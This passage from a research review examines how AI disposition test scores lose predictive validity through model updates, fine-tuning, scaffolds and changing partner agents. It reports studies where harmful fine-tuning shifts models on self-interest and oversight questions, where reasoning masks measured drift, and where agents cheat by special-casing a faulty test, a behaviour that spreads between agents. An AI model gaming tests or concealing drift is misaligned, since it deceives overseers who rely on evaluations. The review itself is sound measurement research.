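After the equal shifts, the March scores still rank the five models in the correct order, but three of the models now fail. Fewer models fail after the unequal shifts, but the model that was most cooperative in March is now the second least cooperative, and the March scores are useless for choosing among the five.

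If the shifts are unrelated to the models' original scores, the correlation between old and new scores is

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + d^2}}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the original scores and *d* is the standard deviation of the shifts. The average shift does not appear in the formula. If *s* is 10 points, the correlation is .89 when *d* is 5 and .45 when *d* is 20. When behaviour in deployment shifts in a way that is unrelated to the test, validity falls by the same factor, so a validity of .60 would drop to .27 in the second case.

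Changes after testing are most likely to reorder models with similar scores. If the standard deviation of the models' scores (*s*) is only 3 points, shifts with a standard deviation of 5 reduce the correlation between original and later scores to .51. This problem is probably common with safety tests, because many models score close to the maximum on them.

For a company that has already deployed model C, only that model's own shift matters.

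### Telling drift from noise

Models can answer the same question differently even when they haven't changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeatedly sent models the same prompts at a temperature of 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. The number of distinct answers was 24 percent of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, and 9 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, which Nicholson ran locally. The study is small and counts harmless rewording as a difference. It also compares two different models, so it can't show that remote serving caused the extra variation.

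Kaplan designed a test of drift that also measures its own noise. It has 30 questions about self-interest (whether the model declines resources or influence that its task does not require) and 30 about oversight (whether it accepts being stopped or modified). Each question comes in six paraphrases, or *probes*, which makes 180 probes per disposition. A further 35 harmful requests test whether the model refuses. The score is the percentage of replies that another AI model classifies as aligned.

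Answers to six paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar, so Kaplan counts each question, rather than each probe, as one independent piece of evidence. A tester who counted all 180 probes as independent would usually be overconfident.

In the *null test*, a model answers every probe twice with nothing changed between rounds, so any difference in the score is noise. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the two self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

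Kaplan then caused drift on purpose in two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which cannot. He fine-tuned them on 6,000 medical questions with answers and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful (the *dose*). The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general.

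On self-interest, the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of about 3 points in Qwen with reasoning on. For Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, whose answers varied more, the shift had to be about 6.5 to 11 points to be detected as reliably. A test this size would therefore often miss a fall from 80 percent to 75 in these cases.

More questions would make smaller shifts detectable, but halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many. Kaplan estimates that detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions. A better classifier would help much less, because the existing one contributed only 2 to 16 percent of the noise.

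### Drift that reasoning hides

The table shows how far the self-interest score fell below the baseline, in percentage points. Kaplan did not train Llama at the two lower doses.

| Share of harmful answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Llama | | | 18.6 | 26.5 | 30.6 |

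Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until the dose reached 90 percent when reasoning was on, but the same weights produced large shifts at much lower doses when it was off. The pattern extended to medical advice itself, where at the 75 percent dose Qwen gave harmful answers to 2 percent of new questions with reasoning on and 42 percent with reasoning off.

In a separate experiment at the 75 percent dose, a few sentences of reasoning hid most of Qwen's drift. Allowing the model 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but Kaplan is less sure of that result.

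One possible reason is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training may have mainly changed how Qwen answers without reasoning first. Reasoning may also let the original safety training override the new tendency. Misaligned reasoning was followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2 percent of replies, so Qwen does not seem to have been planning misbehaviour and then covering it up.

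Kaplan concludes that the drift was present throughout. Readings of Qwen's internal state support this: at the 75 percent dose, the power-seeking reading had moved 71 percent as far as it did at the full dose. But fine-tuning on correct advice also shifted this reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content then added, and did not make Qwen's behaviour any less aligned on self-interest. The internal readings are therefore better evidence that a model has changed than that the change is bad.

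For prediction, the setting the company will use matters more than the one that reveals the model's "real" disposition. If a company tests the 75 percent model with reasoning on and always runs it that way, the drift hardly affects the company. But if the company later switches reasoning off to save money, the score falls from about 95 percent to about 57.

Turning reasoning on or off can also change how models rank. Llama without harmful training gives aligned answers on self-interest about 63 percent of the time. Qwen trained entirely on harmful answers does so 84.5 percent of the time with reasoning on and 44.8 percent with it off, so it ranks above Llama only when reasoning is on.

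An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven dispositions, full harmful training lowered Qwen's self-interest score by about 18 points but its overall score by only 2.6, which was within the noise. Even training on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off, although Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory. A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data should probably not assume that the model's earlier refusal score still holds.

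Kaplan controlled the training, so the study is strong evidence that fine-tuning can make an earlier disposition score wrong. It does not show how often commercial models drift, because it covers only two small models and no provider updates.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

Outside researchers can see that a commercial model's answers have changed, but they usually have to guess why. An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan, they found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8 percent of the time in one case and 7.0 percent in the other. Those models are now out of date, but the study showed that users could not assume a model would behave the same way a few months later.

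Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that the behaviour of two AI models shifted by unequal amounts between tests. They used a benchmark in which one AI model plays a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and another grades the replies of the model under test. In August 2025, the chat version of GPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pointing the user to outside help. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-4o behaved about the same on both dates.

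A new version of GPT-5 is a more likely cause than a difference in procedure, because the researchers used a "latest" name, which OpenAI can redirect to an updated model. The August figures came from the benchmark's original run, so a difference in procedure might have contributed, but it should have affected GPT-4o too.

A pinned snapshot should prevent this kind of change. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case in which it apparently did not. In this experiment, an AI agent chose among 11 ways of answering, such as working step by step. GPT-4o judged its answers, and the agent gave more weight to approaches that won. Liu then measured *coupling*, the extent to which training on one type of task changes the weights that the agent ends up with on another:

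$$\gamma_{A \to B} = \frac{\lVert w_{A \to B} - w_B \rVert}{\lVert w_B \rVert}$$

Here *w*<sub>B</sub> is the set of weights after training on task type B alone, and *w*<sub>A→B</sub> is the set after training on A and then B. The bars denote the length of the vector. A coupling of 0 means the earlier training made no difference.

In May 2026, coupling from text tasks to visual tasks in GPT-4o averaged 1.176 over eight runs. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same named snapshot and got 0 in all eight runs. Liu considers an unannounced update to the model the only plausible explanation.

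Chance can't explain a difference this large, but a measurement fault could. Both batches went through an intermediary service, which might have started sending requests to another model or returning replies that the software could not read. If the agent's weights stayed at their starting values, coupling would be exactly zero every time. Liu excluded a different GPT-4o result of exactly zero as a data artifact.

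When Liu tested the same snapshot through another access route on 27 June, he found strong coupling again, at 0.986 in one replication and 1.254 in another. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, the change should have appeared through the second route too, unless OpenAI had already reversed it or the two routes reached different copies. The June result is therefore weak evidence that the snapshot changed. It shows that a tester can get incompatible results from the same model name within weeks, and a company using that intermediary could have been affected whatever the cause.

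*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) provides more convincing evidence that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Anthropic documents its undated name for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a fixed snapshot. Huang gave the model matched questions about moral dilemmas in June and August 2026 and measured two effects of question format on its answers. With reasoning off, the effect of option order fell by about half, from 0.176 to 0.091. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, stayed at 0.273.

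The exact size of the first change is uncertain because the estimate comes from only 11 matched groups of questions, but two larger comparisons found falls of 41 to 48 percent. Someone who tracked only the second effect would have concluded that the model had not changed.

At low reasoning effort, Sonnet 4.6 wrote an average of 279 characters of reasoning in June and none in August. It also began refusing to answer two veterinary dilemmas.

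According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights and configuration of an existing model stay fixed, but request routing, safety classifiers and sampling can change and cause "minor differences". A change in the serving software would fit Huang's results, especially the new refusals, but Huang could not identify the mechanism. Part of the drift was an improvement in consistency, since the model's answers came to depend less on the order of the options.

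The loss of low-effort reasoning could be more serious. If Kaplan's 75 percent Qwen model were running behind software that silently stopped it from reasoning, its behaviour would change drastically with no change to its weights. This is a risk, but neither study tested that combination.

### How much models change in an ordinary month

Researchers are more likely to write about a model that changed than one that didn't, so striking cases probably overstate typical drift. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) avoided much of this problem by following five chatbot configurations (Mistral, Gemini Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings) for 30 days, from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Twice a day, each configuration scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by recent US presidents on a scale from −5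 to +5, and those of 15 hypothetical reforms on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Comparison of scores for the same presidential action | Average difference | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 | Mistral, 0.55 |
| Same model, 25 days apart | 0.46 to 0.62 | Mistral, about 1.0 |
| Different models, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 | The two Opus settings, 0.38 |

For most of the chatbots, waiting 25 days changed a judgment less than switching to another model did. Much of the 25-day difference most likely came from the order in which Vasilyev listed the actions, rather than from drift. The order was the same for both runs on a given day but changed each day, and runs one day apart differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day. Runs 25 days apart differed by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral.

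Huang found similar stability in two other Claude models. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer to 97.5 percent of identical prompts after four weeks, and Sonnet 4.5 to 98.8 percent after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated only 85.6 percent of its answers after 3 to 14 days, but its average stance on the dilemmas moved by 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Even so, Vasilyev identified three changes in the services during the month. On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chatbot, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. The chatbot's average confidence in its judgments of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50. Its scores also moved much closer to those of the other models, so an earlier ranking of the chatbots by how harshly or generously they judged would have been out of date.

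Opus 5 changed temporarily, giving markedly more neutral judgments on five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September. On those days, 14.3 percent of its scores for presidential actions at the maximum effort setting were zero, compared with 2.5 percent on the other days before 22 September. Its judgments returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and remained so. Both effort settings had changed together, which resembles an equal shift and suggests a shared cause, but Vasilyev does not know what it was.

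Sonnet 5 usually gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2026, but on six days it gave August. On those days its comments were about 16 percent longer, and its average score for the reforms was 3.41 instead of 3.67. Its scores for presidential actions hardly changed. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but because all these changes coincided, it is plausible that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

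Mistral's behaviour changed in one lasting step, while Opus 5 changed and then changed back. None of these changes resembles the smooth decline of a simplex. Someone who tested Opus 5 on 14 September and again on 23 September would have found much the same model both times and missed the week of changed behaviour in between. Vasilyev also describes a study in which Cen and colleagues questioned twelve models nearly every day during the 2024 US election campaign and saw both slow drift and sudden jumps.

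Vasilyev's results are the best evidence here that a score can still describe a model fairly well after a month, but they concern opinions about government policy. A model could give the same opinion of a healthcare law while becoming less likely to keep its agreements. A month is also short for a company that plans to rely on a test for a year.

### When a successor takes over

Replacing a model with a successor is usually a more thorough change, because the provider has trained a new model. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks related to trustworthiness. With three prompt templates per benchmark, there were 180 evaluations and 36,000 individual decisions. The average change from one generation to the next was well above what chance would produce if the models had stayed the same,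 and this held when any one benchmark or family was left out.

This average ignores the direction of each change, so it does not show that the models became less trustworthy. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard versions, so the study is better evidence that successor models differ than of how much they differ on the usual tests.

Kaplan mentions a related study in which Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. According to Kaplan, neither Naser nor Kirgis and colleagues state how small a change their measurements could detect. This omission matters little for a reversal as large as GPT-5's, but it makes smaller differences between versions hard to interpret.

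A predecessor's score is probably still a better guide to its successor's performance than no score at all. In Vasilyev's data, the three Claude configurations were closer to one another than to Gemini or Mistral, so models from the same provider may well share tendencies. But this similarity does not show that a successor meets a minimum standard. If model C passed with 85 percent and successors typically score within 15 points of their predecessors, model C's successor could easily score 70 and fail.

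## Changes in the deployment setting and in the other agents

A disposition test can stop predicting behaviour even if the model stays the same. The company may give the model new tools, reword its instructions or let it deal with new suppliers, and the suppliers may replace their own agents. The model then behaves differently because its circumstances have changed. The nearest equivalent for people is the changing-task account, in which a test score stays accurate while the work comes to depend on other things.

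### Cooperation as a response rule

How often an agent cooperates usually depends on whom it is dealing with. We can therefore describe a cooperative disposition as a *response rule*, a list of how often the agent cooperates with each type of counterpart. Its expected cooperation rate is a weighted average:

$$E = \sum_j q_j\,c_j$$

Here *c*<sub>j</sub> is how often the agent cooperates with counterparts of type *j*, and *q*<sub>j</sub> is the share of its interactions with that type. A model's weights and settings determine the *c* values, but the *q* values depend largely on other people's choices.

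Suppose there are only two types of counterpart, cooperators and defectors. Agent U cooperates 80 percent of the time with anyone. Agent R cooperates 100 percent of the time with cooperators and 10 percent with defectors. If 90 percent of counterparts are cooperators, R's expected cooperation rate is .90 × 1.00 + .10 × .10 = .91, higher than U's .80. If only half are cooperators, R's rate drops to .55 and U's is still .80. The two rates are equal when about 78 percent of counterparts are cooperators.

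The next table adds three agents. The tester uses a population with 90 percent cooperators. The last three columns show each agent's cooperation rate in different deployments. All figures except the correlations are percentages.

| Agent | With cooperators | With defectors | Test: 90% cooperators | 70% cooperators | 50% cooperators | 10% cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
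| R | 100 | 10 | 91 | 73 | 55 | 19 |
| S | 90 | 50 | 86 | 78 | 70 | 54 |
| T | 70 | 40 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 43 |
| V | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average | 80 | 48 | 77 | 70 | 64 | 51 |
| Correlation with test | | | 1.00 | .83 | .24 | −.35 |

Even though no agent's response rule has changed, the correlation between test and deployment falls from 1.00 to .24 when the share of cooperators drops to half, and it turns negative when most counterparts defect.

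When the share of cooperators changes, each agent's rate changes by that amount times the difference between its first two columns. The order changes because this difference is 90 points for R and zero for U and V.

A tester's report is much more useful to a company if it gives the two rates separately. From R's rates of 100 and 10 percent, the company can calculate that R will cooperate 55 percent of the time in an evenly split market. It can't calculate this from R's overall score of 91 alone.

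Validity can also fall because the counterparts bring out the same behaviour in every agent. Suppose a test correlates .60 with agents' true rates of keeping agreements. These rates average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the company observes 100 agreements per agent. Chance adds an error of about 4 points to each observed rate, so the observed validity is .58. Now suppose every supplier starts to penalise broken agreements. The agents' true rates rise to an average of 98 percent with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the chance error falls to 1.4 points. Observed validity drops to .35, although the test still correlates .60 with the true rates. If every agent kept every agreement, the correlation would be undefined because the rates would not vary.

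This is range restriction, and it does the company no harm while the penalties last. But the company can no longer tell from the deployment records which agents would break agreements if the penalties ended.

### Scaffolds, wording and deadlines

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks covering social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the results.

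The table gives the percentage of safe answers. It leaves out Gemini 3 Pro, which has no sycophancy results and so no comparable overall score. The last row gives correlations calculated from the five models' scores.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 66.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 69.0 | 66.8 |
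| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 70.8 | 55.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 |
| Correlation with direct | | .96 | .88 | .42 |

The direct scores predict the ReAct scores well and the map-reduce scores much less well. The .88 correlation between the direct and multi-agent scores depends on Opus scoring far above the rest. Among the other four models, the correlation is −.86. Their multi-agent scores are all within 2 points of one another, so their order may be mostly noise, but a company choosing among those four would have gained nothing from the direct scores.

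Averages across models hid some of the largest effects. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, while the average across all models hardly changed.

It is less clear that map-reduce makes models behave worse. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up usually removed the answer options from the parts, which probably explains much of the drop. However, when Gringras asked whole questions in open-ended form, scores on three of the safety benchmarks rose by about 5 to 20 points, so open-ended questions do not in themselves make models look less safe. The experiment is strong evidence that a score obtained without a scaffold may not hold under a scaffold that rearranges the task, but weaker evidence about whether the behaviour itself would improve or worsen.

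Ability scores depend on the scaffold too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by up to 28 percentage points. One of the scaffolds had different tools, which may account for part of the gap.

Changing the wording of a cooperation game can reverse how models rank by cooperation rate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four older open models play against copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 points. When the prompt named the game and called the actions Cooperate and Defect, the three larger models cooperated in every round and Llama-3-8B in 2 percent of rounds. When the prompt left the game unnamed and called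 the actions Circle and Square, the larger models cooperated in 36 to 52 percent of rounds and Llama-3-8B in 72 percent. Supply contracts rarely label an option "defect", so a test that does may measure the models' reaction to the word.

The size of the payoffs and the language of the prompt could also matter. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that researchers often measure a model's cooperation rate with a single set of payoffs, which makes it hard to tell whether the rate reflects a stable property of the model or an effect of those payoffs.

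A known end date also changes behaviour. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games and told them how many rounds each game would last. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. A company that tested Gemini 3 Pro in the middle of long relationships would badly mispredict how it behaves when a contract is about to expire.

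### The same models with different partners

Affonso also measured how often each model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected, which is close to a response rule. The first two columns below show these rates for five of the models. The other three show the weighted average of the two rates, calculated for partners who cooperate on 90, 50 or 10 percent of moves. All figures except the correlations are percentages.

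| Model | After cooperation | After defection | 90% cooperative | 50% cooperative | 10% cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 84 | 49 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 75 | 42 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 65 | 37 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 15 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Correlation with 90% | | | | .98 | .08 |

If partners were evenly split between cooperating and defecting, these models would keep nearly the same ranking but cooperate much less. Claude Opus 4.6 would still come first, but its cooperation rate would fall from 84 percent to 49 percent. If nearly all partners defected, the ranking would no longer hold, because Llama 3.3 70B cooperates slightly more after a defection than after cooperation.

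These projections are rough because they assume that a model reacts only to its partner's last move and that the partner's behaviour does not depend on the model's. Real partners retaliate, so a model that defects after one bad round can turn a cooperative partner into a hostile one.

In the version of Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment that names the game, each of the three larger models cooperated in all 50 rounds with a copy of itself and with either of the other two. But when paired with Llama-3-8B, which nearly always defects, each cooperated in about three rounds or fewer on average. A tester who paired the models only with copies of themselves would have given all three a perfect score for cooperation and would not have learned how they react to a defector.

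Newer models show the same problem in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Each model wrote strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma after neutral, cooperative or aggressive prompts. The neutral strategies of Claude 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro all cooperated at least 99.9 percent of the time with other neutral strategies, but 29, 9 and 63 percent of the time, respectively, with aggressive ones. Part of that spread comes from the opponents, because each model's strategies faced aggressive strategies from the same model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's were unusually mild. A fair comparison would test every model's neutral strategies against the same aggressive strategies.

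Cooperation can also depend on whether an agent keeps the same partner. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when their partners kept changing. Qwen cooperated in every round in both settings. With changing partners, Gemma's rate fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Phi was therefore less cooperative than people with a fixed partner but more cooperative with changing ones. A tester who assumes that models react to a setting as people do could wrongly predict whether cooperation will rise or fall when the setting changes.

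### A few defectors in a large group

Small changes in the mix of agents can have larger effects than the weighted average predicts. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed five agents that always defect in a population of 104 playing five rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The defectors lowered the overall cooperation rate from .954 to .830 when the agents ran on GPT-5.5, and from .779 to .654 when they ran on GLM-4.7.

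The lower rates include the defectors' own moves. Excluding those moves, the other 99 GPT-5.5 agents had a cooperation rate of about .87, a fall of about 8 points. Each of these agents should have met a defector in roughly 5 percent of its games. Even if it always defected in those games and otherwise behaved as before, its cooperation rate would have fallen by less than 5 points. The rest of the fall suggests that the agents also became less cooperative with one another, perhaps because they carried a memory of earlier rounds into later games.

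In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose response rules could not change. They prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to act either for the group or selfishly. Each model wrote strategies and then turned them into computer code. The researchers mixed the two kinds of strategy in groups of 4 to 256 players.

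In one game, each player could contribute to a common pot that was doubled and shared equally. The group's total payoff collapsed for Claude and GPT when only about 40 percent of the strategies were group-minded. Many of these strategies cooperate only if enough other players cooperated in the previous round, so one player's defection can lead others to defect. For Gemini, the total payoff held up well even when every strategy was selfish.

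In a different game, players harvested a shared resource that grows back unless they take too much. Gemini did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 it reached only half of the possible payoff, even when every strategy was group-minded. Under the same condition, Claude and GPT did well at every group size. The safest model in one game and group size is therefore a poor choice in another.

The effect of the mix can change direction as the mix changes. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) replaced a growing share of the agents on a grid with agents that act at random. A measure of how persistently agents cooperate rose from .579 with no random agents to .650 with 40 percent, then fell to .518 with 90 percent, so testing only the two extremes would have missed the peak.

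A cooperative disposition can be a disadvantage if the criterion is how well the group does rather than how often its members cooperate. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) found that smaller models in simulated fishing communities often survived longer when instructed to be selfish, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved.

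### How cheating spreads between agents

The studies so far mostly compare separate groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, also followed groups from round to round, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents' weights stayed fixed, and most agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit a particular test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got the faulty test to pass, for example by checking for that test's input and returning the wrong answer the test expected.

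Vaid found that 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which the system marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Some of the change came from the instructions rather than from other agents. Of 68 lone agents who read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who had an empty team record and did not read this, 4 cheated.

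The models had different response rules. The table gives the percentage of agents who cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |

GPT-4.1 cheated least when the record contained no cheats, but it cheated much more than Terra when the record contained a single accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved more like agent U. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

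Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the round after the first cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached 12 percent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none.

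The weighted average works here too. If a tenth of the agents have a cheating neighbour, we would expect about 6 percent to cheat (.10 × 44 + .90 × 2). If two-thirds have one, we would expect about 30 percent to cheat. But in these networks the agents' own behaviour determines how many have a cheating neighbour, because each agent that cheats becomes a cheating neighbour for six others in the next round. A test of one agent cannot show how quickly that share will grow, even if it measures the agent's response rule perfectly.

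The gap between 44 and 2 percent probably overstates the effect of a neighbour's cheating somewhat, because cheating neighbours after the first one were not assigned at random. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Still, the experiments with planted records controlled what each agent saw, and they leave little doubt that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

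Variation disappeared in the networks on a second programming problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so someone who used only that problem would have had no cheating to predict.

The effect of seeing a cheat lasted as long as the agent kept the conversation in memory. In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Whether an old encounter still affects an agent's behaviour can therefore depend on how much of its past the scaffold lets it remember.

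### Different partners and changing partners

Most of these experiments compare one set of partners with another at about the same time. They show how much behaviour would change if the partners changed, but not how quickly real partners change, which determines how long a test score remains useful. A score for a model that is extremely sensitive to defectors could stay predictive for years in a stable market, while a less sensitive model's score could stop being predictive within weeks if many companies switched to more aggressive agents at once.

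Possible partners have changed between model generations. In Affonso's data, cooperation fell from 50.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Suppose a company keeps Claude Opus 4.6 while a supplier replaces GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano. If the supplier's agents cooperated at exactly those rates, Opus's expected cooperation would drop from about 49 percent to about 6 percent. GPT-4o Mini would probably cooperate more than 50.3 percent of the time with a partner as cooperative as Opus, so the real drop could be larger. These figures are projected from separate measurements, and Affonso did not observe such a replacement.

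Simulations suggest one way a whole population of agents could drift. Willis and colleagues modelled 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions of others whose agents earned more. In groups of 64, only 9 to 19 percent of users ended up with group-minded instructions, depending on the game, and groups achieved 4 to 23 percent of the possible payoff. In groups of four, the figures were 18 to 56 percent and 57 to 91 percent. *CoopEval* (2026) found similar pressure against cooperation when agents had no mechanism to support it. Modern models mostly defected in every game, and more cooperative models such as GPT-4o disappeared as the population adapted. Both simulations assume that success spreads by imitation. Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, and do not claim to predict how quickly a real population would change.

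*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the partner's strategy was replaced with another partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The language models adjusted to the change, but about 25 rounds later than human players did. Using the weighted average means assuming that an agent responds to its current partners, so the average can be wrong for some time after a change. If a reliable supplier starts breaking agreements, a model that adapts slowly may go on cooperating at its old rate, and its test score will seem to remain valid until it reacts.

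Vaid's network experiments come closest to showing a test score become less predictive over time while the model stays fixed, but they cover only a few rounds of one task. A company's suppliers may take months to change their agents, and none of these experiments followed real deployments for that long.

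## Measuring how fast an AI disposition test loses validity

To measure how fast a disposition test loses validity, a researcher has to show first that it predicts behaviour, and then compare its results with behaviour again as the models and the parties they interact with change. If the test has no validity at the start, there is no decay to measure. This is a practical problem for AI agents, because some of the easiest tests to run predict very little even on the day of testing.

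### Initial validity

The easiest test is to ask a model about itself. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about typical AI habits, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. People then rated samples of the models' answers to ordinary prompts for the same habits. Across five scales, the average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was .09. For cautiousness, the habit that people rated most reliably, it was −.14. Only wordiness reached .40, which was not clearly different from zero with 25 models.

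The questionnaire was very consistent, with reliabilities of at least .93. The human ratings were noisier, but four of the five correlations were still near zero after correcting for noise in both measures. High reliability is therefore not evidence that a questionnaire predicts anything.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used a framework called STAR to turn questionnaire statements into 2,262 requests for advice, each with two opposing courses of action. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, most models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. Self-ratings and shares of recommendations are on different scales, so this mismatch alone wouldn't make the questionnaire useless. Its validity would still have been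 high if the models that rated themselves least impulsive had also given the least impulsive advice, but the self-ratings often failed to predict how the models ranked on the impulsiveness of their advice.

More specific questions can predict behaviour better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, then gave them that task in either the same conversation or a separate one. The table shows the average correlations between the models' reports and their behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one kind of session matched its behaviour in the other.

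| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
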